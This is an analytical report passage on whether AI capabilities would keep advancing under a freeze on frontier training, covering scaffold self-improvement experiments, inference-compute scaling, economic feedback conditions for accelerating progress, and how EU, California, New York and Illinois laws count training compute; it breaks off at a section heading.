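An experiment from October 2026 separates what a fixed model can discover from what it gains by improving its own scaffold. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026), an independent researcher, gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 up to an hour at a time to work on problems whose answers a program could check. Over six days, at a cost of about $180 in model use, the agents worked on fourteen problems and beat the best published results on four open problems in quantum information.

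The system could also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes. It tested only one such change, which added four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. With the advice, the score on familiar tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the score on held-out tasks stayed at 1.000. But the cost doubled, and the system's own rules allowed an increase of at most 50%, so it rejected the change. All the discoveries came from the scaffold without any self-written changes. Ganesan edited the search strategies and task notes by hand, and says these edits were decisive for several results.

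Of 104 recorded runs, 39 improved on the solution they started from, but in eight of those, at least part of the gain came from a flawed scoring program. On the six problems for which Ganesan plots every attempt, every new best solution came in the first two rounds of a session. The experiment shows that cheap inference and an exact checker can produce new results without changing the model. It used one main model and no matched comparisons, so it gives no evidence about transfer.

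### What lies behind the gains

An evolved scaffold (often called a harness) may score higher because it fits the particular test or because it uses more computing. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates these effects across 11 models and three methods of evolving scaffolds. In the 21 settings with statistically significant gains, overfitting and extra computing explained a large share of the improvement, and gains often failed to carry over to new tasks. One way to guard against overfitting is to hide the test that decides which changes are kept. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own scaffold, keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which introduced AIDE², still reports repeated improvements under a fixed evaluation budget.

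A better scaffold may also make a model more dependable without widening the range of problems it can solve. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared a 20-billion-weight OpenAI model in an optimised scaffold with a 120-billion-weight one. On a test of legal questions, the small model led by 16 points when each had one attempt. The large model overtook it at 11 attempts, and after 64 attempts the large model had solved 60% of the questions and the small model 56%. Optimisation helped the small model use abilities it already had, but its range was still narrower than the large model's.

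The model must also be good enough to use the scaffold. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) covers nine attempts to evolve scaffolds for planning tasks. The three models with the poorest initial plans gained nothing. Four of the five with better plans and room for improvement gained 0.063 to 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A strong model in a good scaffold may gain little from further changes to the scaffold. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 70.8% of a set of command-line tasks with its original scaffold, and none of ten new scaffolds did better. The same model gained 17 points in the *Mendel Gödel Machine* experiment, where the original scaffold was much weaker. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the gain from evolving a scaffold comes from repairing a poor one. A frontier laboratory that has already worked on its scaffolds for years should expect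 smaller gains.

### Where the returns flatten

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when frontier models get far more tokens than usual. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Because the team extended some token budgets much further than others, the last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

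| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
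| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench rate comes from a small budget increase. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Still, the results differ too much to support a single rule about when a larger budget stops helping. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off early, while later models generally kept improving. In one of the cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

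In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which is seldom available in research. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

Liu, Mang and colleagues followed agents for even longer, up to 100 million tokens, on fourteen problems that included machine-learning research and kernel optimisation. They compared each agent with the simplest alternative, solving the problem from scratch many times and keeping the best result. If 11 independent attempts are equally likely to be the best, the best of ten beats the remaining one 10 times in 11. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, that is a lead of 400 points, and each further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400.

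At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, because they built on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that when the results were pooled. At that stage, starting again works better than carrying on. On the packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, winning about 82% of comparisons. Liu, Mang and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then struggles to abandon it. If so, better scaffolds could let agents keep improving at larger budgets.

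Unlike the AI agents, the leading contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days gained more with each doubling of time. In the one contest that the researchers compared hour by hour, the top ten people overtook the agents within days. The comparison somewhat favours people because it selects those who finished at the top, including anyone who made a late breakthrough. Still, it suggests that agents learn less than experts do from working on a problem for a long time.

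Updating the weights didn't remove the plateau either. When the researchers trained a 20-billion-weight model on its own attempts at the packing problem, it briefly improved faster than repeated sampling and then slowed down. This test covered only one small model on one problem, so frontier models with more training might behave differently.

### Trading training for inference

Developers can reach a given level of performance with less training if the model uses more compute on each answer. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson described this tradeoff for Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models became common, and noted that it works only over a limited range. Snell and colleagues later showed that a smaller model given more inference compute can outperform a larger one on some difficult reasoning tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the gain depends on the task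 and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

Using more compute per answer instead of training a larger model saves compute overall if the model answers a few hard questions, but not if it serves a mass market. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 by using ten times as much compute per answer. The developer saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training. If the larger model needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the smaller one needs an extra 3.6 × 10^12 to do the same work, which uses up the saving after the equivalent of 2.5 × 10^13 of the larger model's tokens. At the 10^13 tokens a day that Chan and colleagues assume for OpenAI, that takes two and a half days. A laboratory that was not allowed to train the larger model might use the extra compute for its own research but not for every customer.

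Much recent progress may depend on spending on inference. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much in total. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord concluded that unsustainable spending had driven part of the measured progress, but he called the evidence moderate because the chart covered few models and the prices for OpenAI's were estimates. He has also argued that the growth of inference weakens rules based on training compute.

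Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that progress depends on inference scaling only if a model's cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same work, since longer tasks take people more time too. For example, if one model does an hour's work for $10 and its successor does eight hours' work for $80, the cost per task has risen eightfold, but both models cost a twelfth of the human wage. The paper suggests that most of the progress in 2025 probably did not depend on such a rise, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

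The results from McFadyen and colleagues fit Redwood Research's view better, since newer models usually did more with the same large budget. But the newer models' advantage was often clearest at large budgets, so the size of the budget mattered too. The dispute matters less for a ban on training than it seems, because Ord and Redwood both expect the returns from any one model to level off as its budget grows, and a laboratory can't move to a better model without training.

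### Cheaper inference

OpenAI's rewritten kernels let the same chips do about a quarter more work. A gain of this size helps little on a single problem, because the best of 125 attempts beats the best of 100 only 56% of the time. A laboratory with many separate tasks, however, can complete about a quarter more of them. Ten such gains, compounded, would multiply its output by 9.3, though each would probably be harder to find than the one before.

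Better chips could save more. In one of Ganesan's later projects, agents redesigned a small open-source circuit for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a language model. In a simulation of the finished layout, the new circuit used 78% less energy per operation. Real savings would probably be smaller, because the starting design was not a hand-optimised commercial one and the simulation used a predictive model of the manufacturing process. A laboratory would also have to get the chip made, so a new design would help little during a short halt.

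### Distillation, the border case

Inference can also produce better training data. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts. With 64 attempts and a reliable checker, the system succeeds about 96% of the time, but it needs 20 attempts on average to find each solution. If the laboratory trains the model on the successful attempts, the model may learn to succeed on the first try. It can then use repeated attempts to solve harder problems, and those solutions become the next training set.

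Without training, the laboratory collects the same solutions, but the model still succeeds on only 5% of attempts. The laboratory could put some solutions into the prompt as examples, but only as many as the model can read at once. *Harness-S* (2026) shows how training can retain what a model achieves with different scaffolds. When a model fails in its basic scaffold, the method tries other scaffolds and trains the successful behaviour into the model's weights.

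If laboratories were allowed to run small experiments, they could test on small networks whether the collected data improved training. The data would then become part of the overhang, available for the first large run. If they were allowed to train models below a threshold, they could repeatedly complete the cycle with those models.

### Whether fixed weights have a ceiling

In principle, there is no sharp limit on what a fixed model can solve. If it gives every possible token some probability, it would eventually write any program or proof short enough to fit in its output, and a perfect checker could identify it. In practice, the limit is the compute needed to generate and check attempts. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts may be worth finding, but one that appears once in a trillion would take too much compute to find.

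The evidence that returns diminish is strong, with similar results from separate teams, many models and several kinds of method. The evidence for a firm practical ceiling is much weaker. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and treat their results as a lower bound, and several of their newest models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. The experiments with evolving scaffolds mostly used small models and ran for days or weeks. None of them resembles a long halt in training, when the best engineers would work almost entirely on getting more out of existing models.

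If new training runs stopped, models would probably improve quickly at first and then more slowly. The largest gains would probably be in work that a program can score, such as kernels, mathematics and chip designs. This excludes training methods, because testing them requires training.

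## Whether progress speeds up when no successor is trained

If a model with fixed weights finds a way to run on less compute, a laboratory can get more research out of the same chips, and some of that research may reduce the compute needed again. These gains could compound or fade, depending on how much each step adds. Economists have worked out a condition for compounding in the ordinary case, where laboratories keep training new models, and it also shows what a halt on training would remove.

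### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems alone can speed up AI progress while outside inputs, such as chips and human researchers, stay constant. They express the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%.

The simplest version is the equation that Chan and colleagues used, *dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is research effort, and *dA/dt* is the rate at which researchers improve *A*.

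1. The higher level of *A* changes the rate of improvement directly, by (1−β)%. If ideas get harder to find quickly, this is close to zero or negative.
2. Better methods make the next model more capable, by *s*%.
3. Each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by *e*%, so effort rises by *e* × *s*% and the rate of improvement by a further λ × *e* × *s*%.

Progress accelerates if these effects add up to more than 1%, because *A* then grows by a larger percentage each year. So (1−β) + λ × *e* × *s* must exceed 1, which is the same as

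(λ/β) × *e* × *s* > 1.

The first factor, λ/β, is the return to research. During steady growth it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. The condition applies only at a given moment. All three factors can change, so an acceleration can start and then stop.

### Whether current systems meet it

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have all grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. They assume that improving methods by a given proportion raises the index as much as increasing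 compute by the same proportion, which makes *s* about 6.5.

They have almost no direct evidence for *e*, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, each index point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

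The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than the condition requires. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the first version of Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Meeting the condition would have required roughly a tenfold gain over that period.

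Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Making staff faster raises research output less than proportionally, since research also needs chips. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would average only 2–4% a point over 16 points. But such an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the bar. Cunningham and colleagues also believe *e* is increasing.

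The bar depends on how fast methods have been improving. Keeping the growth of research effort at 3x a year and *s* at 6.5 gives the following:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year (pre-training, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5x a year (pre-training, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x a year (pre-training) | 1.00 | 15% |
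| 3.5x a year (all training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10x a year (all training) | 2.10 | 7% |

The last row suggests that current systems already meet the condition, but its numbers are inconsistent. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. If *s* is 6.5 points per factor of 2.7, effective compute has grown about 8.6-fold a year, so methods can't have contributed 10x unless training runs were shrinking. If training compute grew 4.5x a year and methods 10x, *s* would have to be about 3.7, and the bar would go back up to 13%. The value of 6.5 may well be too high in any case, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a simple comparison across models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

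Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate *e*, which gives a lower answer. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the effect of AI labour on total research effort equals the share of the budget that pays for research inference. They estimate that one index point is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If inference took 10% of the budget, each point would therefore raise research effort by only 1.5–3%. Inference would need to take at least 50% of the budget to reach the bar, and at the low end of the 15–30% range even 100% would fall just short. Outsiders don't know the real share, and because use has grown so quickly, companies may still be spending less on the agents than they are worth.

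### Money as part of the loop

More capable models also bring in more revenue, which buys more chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek added loops like this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from April 2026. When several quantities feed one another, the system as a whole can amplify itself even if no single loop exceeds 1. It does so if the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of all their effects on one another exceeds 1.

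Cunningham and colleagues express this as a sum of three terms. The first is the condition above, the second covers revenue spent on training compute and data, and the third covers revenue spent on experiments and research inference. Progress accelerates if the sum is above 1.

This could change the conclusion about current systems. At 9% a point, the first term is about 0.56. AI companies' revenue has grown around 3x a year while the index rose 14 points a year, or about 8% a point. If capability caused all of that growth, the loop from revenue to training compute would add another 0.51, for a total of about 1.07 before counting data, experiments or inference. Both inputs are generous, because some revenue comes from customers slowly adopting existing models, and investors pay for much of the companies' spending. Still, a company below the 15% bar can take part in an acceleration driven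 partly by money for more chips, not by software alone.

### Forethought's estimates for full automation

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, asked what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research and the stock of chips stayed constant. Here too, progress speeds up only if *r*, the return to research, is above 1. At *r* = 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, while at *r* = 0.7 it takes 35% more.

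Eth and Davidson's central estimate of *r* for image recognition, their best historical match, was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their estimates for less relevant fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for post-training, scaffolds and new capabilities, which these figures mostly exclude, they arrived at a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers had made the historical gains while their supply of chips was growing. They put the probability that progress would accelerate under these conditions at 30–60%.

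The estimate depends more on the corrections than on the data. Each upward correction could double it, the final correction roughly halves it, and all of them are judgements. The range extends well above 1, but so does the uncorrected range for image recognition.

Even with *r* below 1, progress could stay fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together. They therefore warn that a pause on new hardware would not quickly stop AI progress.

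How far progress could accelerate depends on the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated these limits partly by asking people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then ran a simulation that drew uncertain inputs at random. Later, on the forum LessWrong, a co-author agreed with a reader that the real uncertainty about the limits was far wider than the simulation's range. A wider range would make very dramatic accelerations more likely.

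### Training time as a delay

Software methods improve continuously, but a model improves only when someone trains a new one, which takes months. Davidson analyzes this problem in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note.

Davidson's central guess is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a laboratory must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most, because a laboratory that would otherwise need only one doubling would need two.

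He also built a simple simulation that starts when AI systems have just automated all AI research. It assigns half the chips to searching for better methods and half to continuing to train the model. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the equations, though in reality progress would reach some limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
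|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times longer, far more than 20%. The difference arises because the simulation's training runs are still long when automation arrives, whereas the simpler analysis assumes that laboratories will have gradually shortened them by then. Despite the title, the simulation adds new training to the existing model instead of retraining from scratch, which could take longer still.

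Eth and Davidson make a similar argument about training time. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, an endless series of runs takes 20 months in total. If each takes 75% as long, the total is eight months. A laboratory whose methods became 30 times more efficient could, for example, cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

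All of these workarounds depend on being allowed to train. In Davidson's two-step account, a two-year halt on training has the same effect as a two-year training run that better methods cannot shorten.

### What a freeze removes

If a government stops all training of new frontier models, researchers may still find better methods, so *A* can rise, but the models doing the research stay the same. The response of capability to better methods, *s*, is then zero, which makes the product (λ/β) × *e* × *s* zero even if every index point doubled research effort.

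The economic loops disappear too. Each of the three terms includes the response of capability to better methods, training compute or data, and none of those can improve a model without training. A company could still spend revenue from existing models on more chips and use them to do more research, but this would be growth in an outside input and would not make the models better at research.

If no successor is trained, the only term left in the original condition is 1−β, the direct effect of existing methods on the search for new ones, and it would have to exceed 1 by itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI also find it too small. Research would therefore continue during a freeze, but with constant effort the yearly percentage gain would shrink. If β is 1, close to the value Chan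 and colleagues used, constant effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year. A field that had been improving 3x a year would then improve about 3.2x over a two-year freeze, compared with 9x at its earlier pace.

### The loops that remain

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate training efficiency from inference efficiency. Inference efficiency multiplied by the number of inference chips gives the effective supply of AI labour. More efficient inference therefore lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can look for better training methods or for ways to make inference still more efficient.

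This adds a loop to the ordinary case. A more capable model finds ways to reduce the compute needed for inference, the freed compute runs more AI researchers, and they discover better training methods, which produce a more capable model. Because the terms add together, this loop could push the total above 1 when the main loop alone fell short. But its last step is training a model, so a freeze on training also stops this loop.

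When no successor is trained, the only feedback loop left is within inference. Efficiency savings free some chips, the chips run more AI researchers, and the researchers find more savings. This loop sustains an acceleration only if doubling the AI labour eventually more than doubles inference efficiency. If doubling the labour raised efficiency by a factor of only 1.4, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before. Nobody has measured how much extra AI labour raises efficiency for a model whose weights can't change, and Cunningham and colleagues assume in their derivation that the loop can't sustain itself.

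AI systems should be most useful for this kind of work, because it is easy to check whether a kernel runs faster. But there is often little left to gain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels already achieve 50% of what the hardware allows, perfect kernels would only double the output. Progress can also stall because AI improves one part of a process and not another. If two parts of a computation use the same amount of compute and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, as opposed to a lasting acceleration.

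Davidson's simulation without retraining shows that progress could still accelerate quickly if prompts and tools could improve enough, but it gives no evidence that they can. It represents improvements that take effect at once, such as better prompts, tools and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), and capability becomes infinite within months. Davidson assumes that these improvements have the same returns as software progress as a whole, most of which has come through training new models.

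Historical data on inference has a similar problem. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to run image recognition fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months, slightly faster than the compute needed for training. A more efficient image recogniser is usually a new network that has to be trained, so the finding is not clear evidence of high returns in inference without new training.

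The link from cheaper inference to better training methods also looks weak currently. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's expenditure-horizon study, in which agents' progress on the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Later models have done much better on a related contest, so the link may be getting stronger. If no training were allowed, the link would nearly disappear, because agents couldn't test most of their ideas. If small experiments were allowed, extra AI labour could add to the overhang, but the agents wouldn't become more capable until the freeze ended.

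Better chips are another way to expand the AI workforce without training. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate*, consider feedback through chip technology and chip production separately from feedback through software. Returns to hardware research have been high. Eth and Davidson report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both figures may be too high. Existing models could still help design chips during a training freeze. But this feedback is slow, because manufacturers have to build each new generation of chips and much of the research spending goes on experiments that AI labour can't replace.

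Allowing training below a compute threshold would restore the main loop, though possibly after a delay. If the best existing model was trained with ten times the legal limit, methods would have to become ten times more efficient before a legal model could match it. That would take about two years if efficiency improved 3x a year, or one year at 10x. Until then the old model would remain the best researcher, but laboratories could train smaller models to do routine research more cheaply and run more of them. Once a legal model overtook the old one, each improvement in methods could again produce a better researcher.

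### The overhang after two years

Suppose nobody trains a frontier model for two years, small experiments continue, and the first new run uses as much compute as the last one before the freeze. If methods improve 3x a year during the freeze, they become 9x more efficient, and the new model gains 6.5 × ln(9), or about 14 index points. If progress is half as fast on a log scale, methods improve by the square root of 3, about 1.7x, each year. That makes 3x over two years and a gain of about 7 points. If progress is twice as fast, methods improve 9x a year, or 81x over two years, and the gain is about 29 points.

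| Progress during the freeze | Efficiency after two years | Gain from one run | Time to gain as much at the recent pace | Research effort needed, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x a year | 3x | 7 points | 6 months | 0.9 times the starting level |
| 3x a year | 9x | 14 points | 1 year | 3.6 times |
| 9x a year | 81x | 29 points | 2 years | 36 times |

The fourth column uses Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year. The last column assumes that λ and β are both 1 and that effort jumps when the freeze begins and then stays constant. If research continued with the same people and chips, the result would be close to the top row. Matching the old pace would take almost four times the effort, which laboratories might manage by running agents on the freed chips. The bottom row would take 36 times the effort, which seems unlikely with current agents because research effort depends on useful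 experiments as well as the number of agents.

A freeze would leave a very large overhang if AI systems had already automated research when it began. In the middle case of Davidson's simulation, the initial AI workforce could double software efficiency in 35 days. If a freeze kept that workforce constant and did not restrict its experiments, progress would not accelerate, but the same returns to research would still make software almost 50 times more efficient after two years, enough for one training run to gain about 25 index points.

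All of the gain would arrive with one training run, and the new model could then contribute to the research. If each point increases research effort by 9%, a 14-point gain would more than triple it. Additional chips could make the gain larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. If that growth continued and training runs grew with it, the first run after two years could be 11 times as large as the last, which would add another 15 or 16 points.

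### What scale-dependence does to the overhang

These figures assume that a method gives the same gain at every size of run. If the gain depends on the size of the run, the stock of discoveries would probably grow more slowly during a freeze. Forethought's rate for runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP is a doubling every 13 months, which would give 3.6x, or about 8 index points, over two years of research. Its estimate for the years when runs were growing is a doubling every 7 months, which would give 10.8x, or about 15 points, over the same period.

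Even the slower rate may be too high if a freeze brings no advance as large as the Transformer, which probably made training about 50 times more efficient at 10^18 FLOP. All other advances together made it only about 3 times more efficient over eight years. At that pace, two years of research would make training about 1.3 times more efficient, a gain of less than two points. These estimates exclude reinforcement learning and may miss much of the progress from better data.

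Overlap between methods would shrink the overhang further. Forethought cites a group of Transformer improvements whose separate gains multiply to 3.5x (about 8 index points) but which together gave only 1.3x (about 2 points).

Small experiments can just as easily lead researchers to underestimate the overhang. If a method gives a 2x gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 10x gain at 10^25, an estimate based on the smaller test would be about 4.5 points, but the improvement in the large run would be about 15.

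Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme example, in which capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training compute. Better methods raise *A*, which helps only while *A* is below *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, further discoveries do not improve a run of the same size, so the first run after a freeze might show no gain. If *A* had risen from *T* to 10*T* in the meantime, a run ten times larger would be 100 times as capable, with a factor of ten from the extra compute and another from the methods discovered during the freeze. A limit on the size of runs could therefore prevent most of the overhang from being used even after the freeze ended.

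Laboratories may have found methods that favour large training runs because they were planning large runs. During a long freeze, they would have a reason to look for methods that work in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic groups already do this to some extent. Historical rates of progress would then understate how much a laboratory could achieve with small runs, though nobody has tested by how much.

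## What training compute thresholds in law count and what they miss

Laboratories that learn to get more out of small training runs also get more out of models that stay below a legal compute threshold. As of December 2026, four laws use such thresholds: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. They use training compute to determine which models and companies have extra duties, such as assessing risks, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, but none of them caps training.

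All four laws count the compute used to change a model's weights. None clearly counts inference used for research, so a laboratory can run AI systems as researchers on any number of chips without bringing a model closer to the threshold.

### The European threshold

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can argue otherwise but has the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

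The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation of how to count training compute, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These risks include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

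The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Providers of such models have lighter duties, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

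Providers can base their estimate on chip use or on the model itself. For many language models, training compute is about 6 × weights × training tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights and 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be slightly over the threshold. Samar Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that regulators depend on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

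### Three states with one definition

California's legislature set its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text as reproduced by the legal archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer.

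Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally.

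New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar filing rule, but its framework requirement doesn't start until 2028, when yearly independent audits also become mandatory. The audit requirement is the first in a US law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

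| Law | Compute | Revenue test | Capability test | Designation by an authority | Internal use before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million, for the heavier duties | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

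New York's first version of the law covered more models. Its definition included any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The rewritten law has no such clause. The legislature also replaced a test based on compute spending with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

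### What goes into the count

The EU guidelines are much more detailed than the state laws about which computing to include:

| Computing | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule, except the training of separate reward models | Counts |
| Private synthetic data made by inference | Counts, including discarded samples | No rule |
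| Published synthetic data | Does not count | No rule |
| Discarded experiments | Do not count if only people learn from them | No rule |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | No rule |
| Research inference | No explicit rule | No rule |

Where the state laws have no rule for a kind of computing, the natural interpretation is that it doesn't count, because the definition covers only the training run and later changes to the model. Experiments are therefore probably exempt in all four jurisdictions, even though they account for most of a laboratory's R&D computing.

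The EU threshold counts inference that produces private training data, so *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is a little too simple in classing the threshold as silent on inference. If a laboratory generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The paper also cites four ways to build a very capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. The EU guidelines limit the methods that reuse weights, because a developer that builds on existing weights must normally include the compute that produced them. The guidelines do not address a developer that uses more inference compute when the finished model answers questions.

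Inference used for research is harder to classify. The Commission generally expects providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, but they may leave out computing that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples include exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. If AI agents run the experiments, interpret the results and write the new training code, it isn't obvious that humans have learnt the lessons.

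The laboratory would probably have the better case if a strict regulator argued that the exemption doesn't apply and that the agents' computing belongs in the total. The Act refers to computation used for a model's training, which hardly describes an agent reading old logs, and a person who approved the new recipe could claim to have learnt from it. It would also be hard to divide a year of research among the models that benefited. However, the Commission notes that its list of exemptions may change as the technology evolves.

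### One laboratory under four laws

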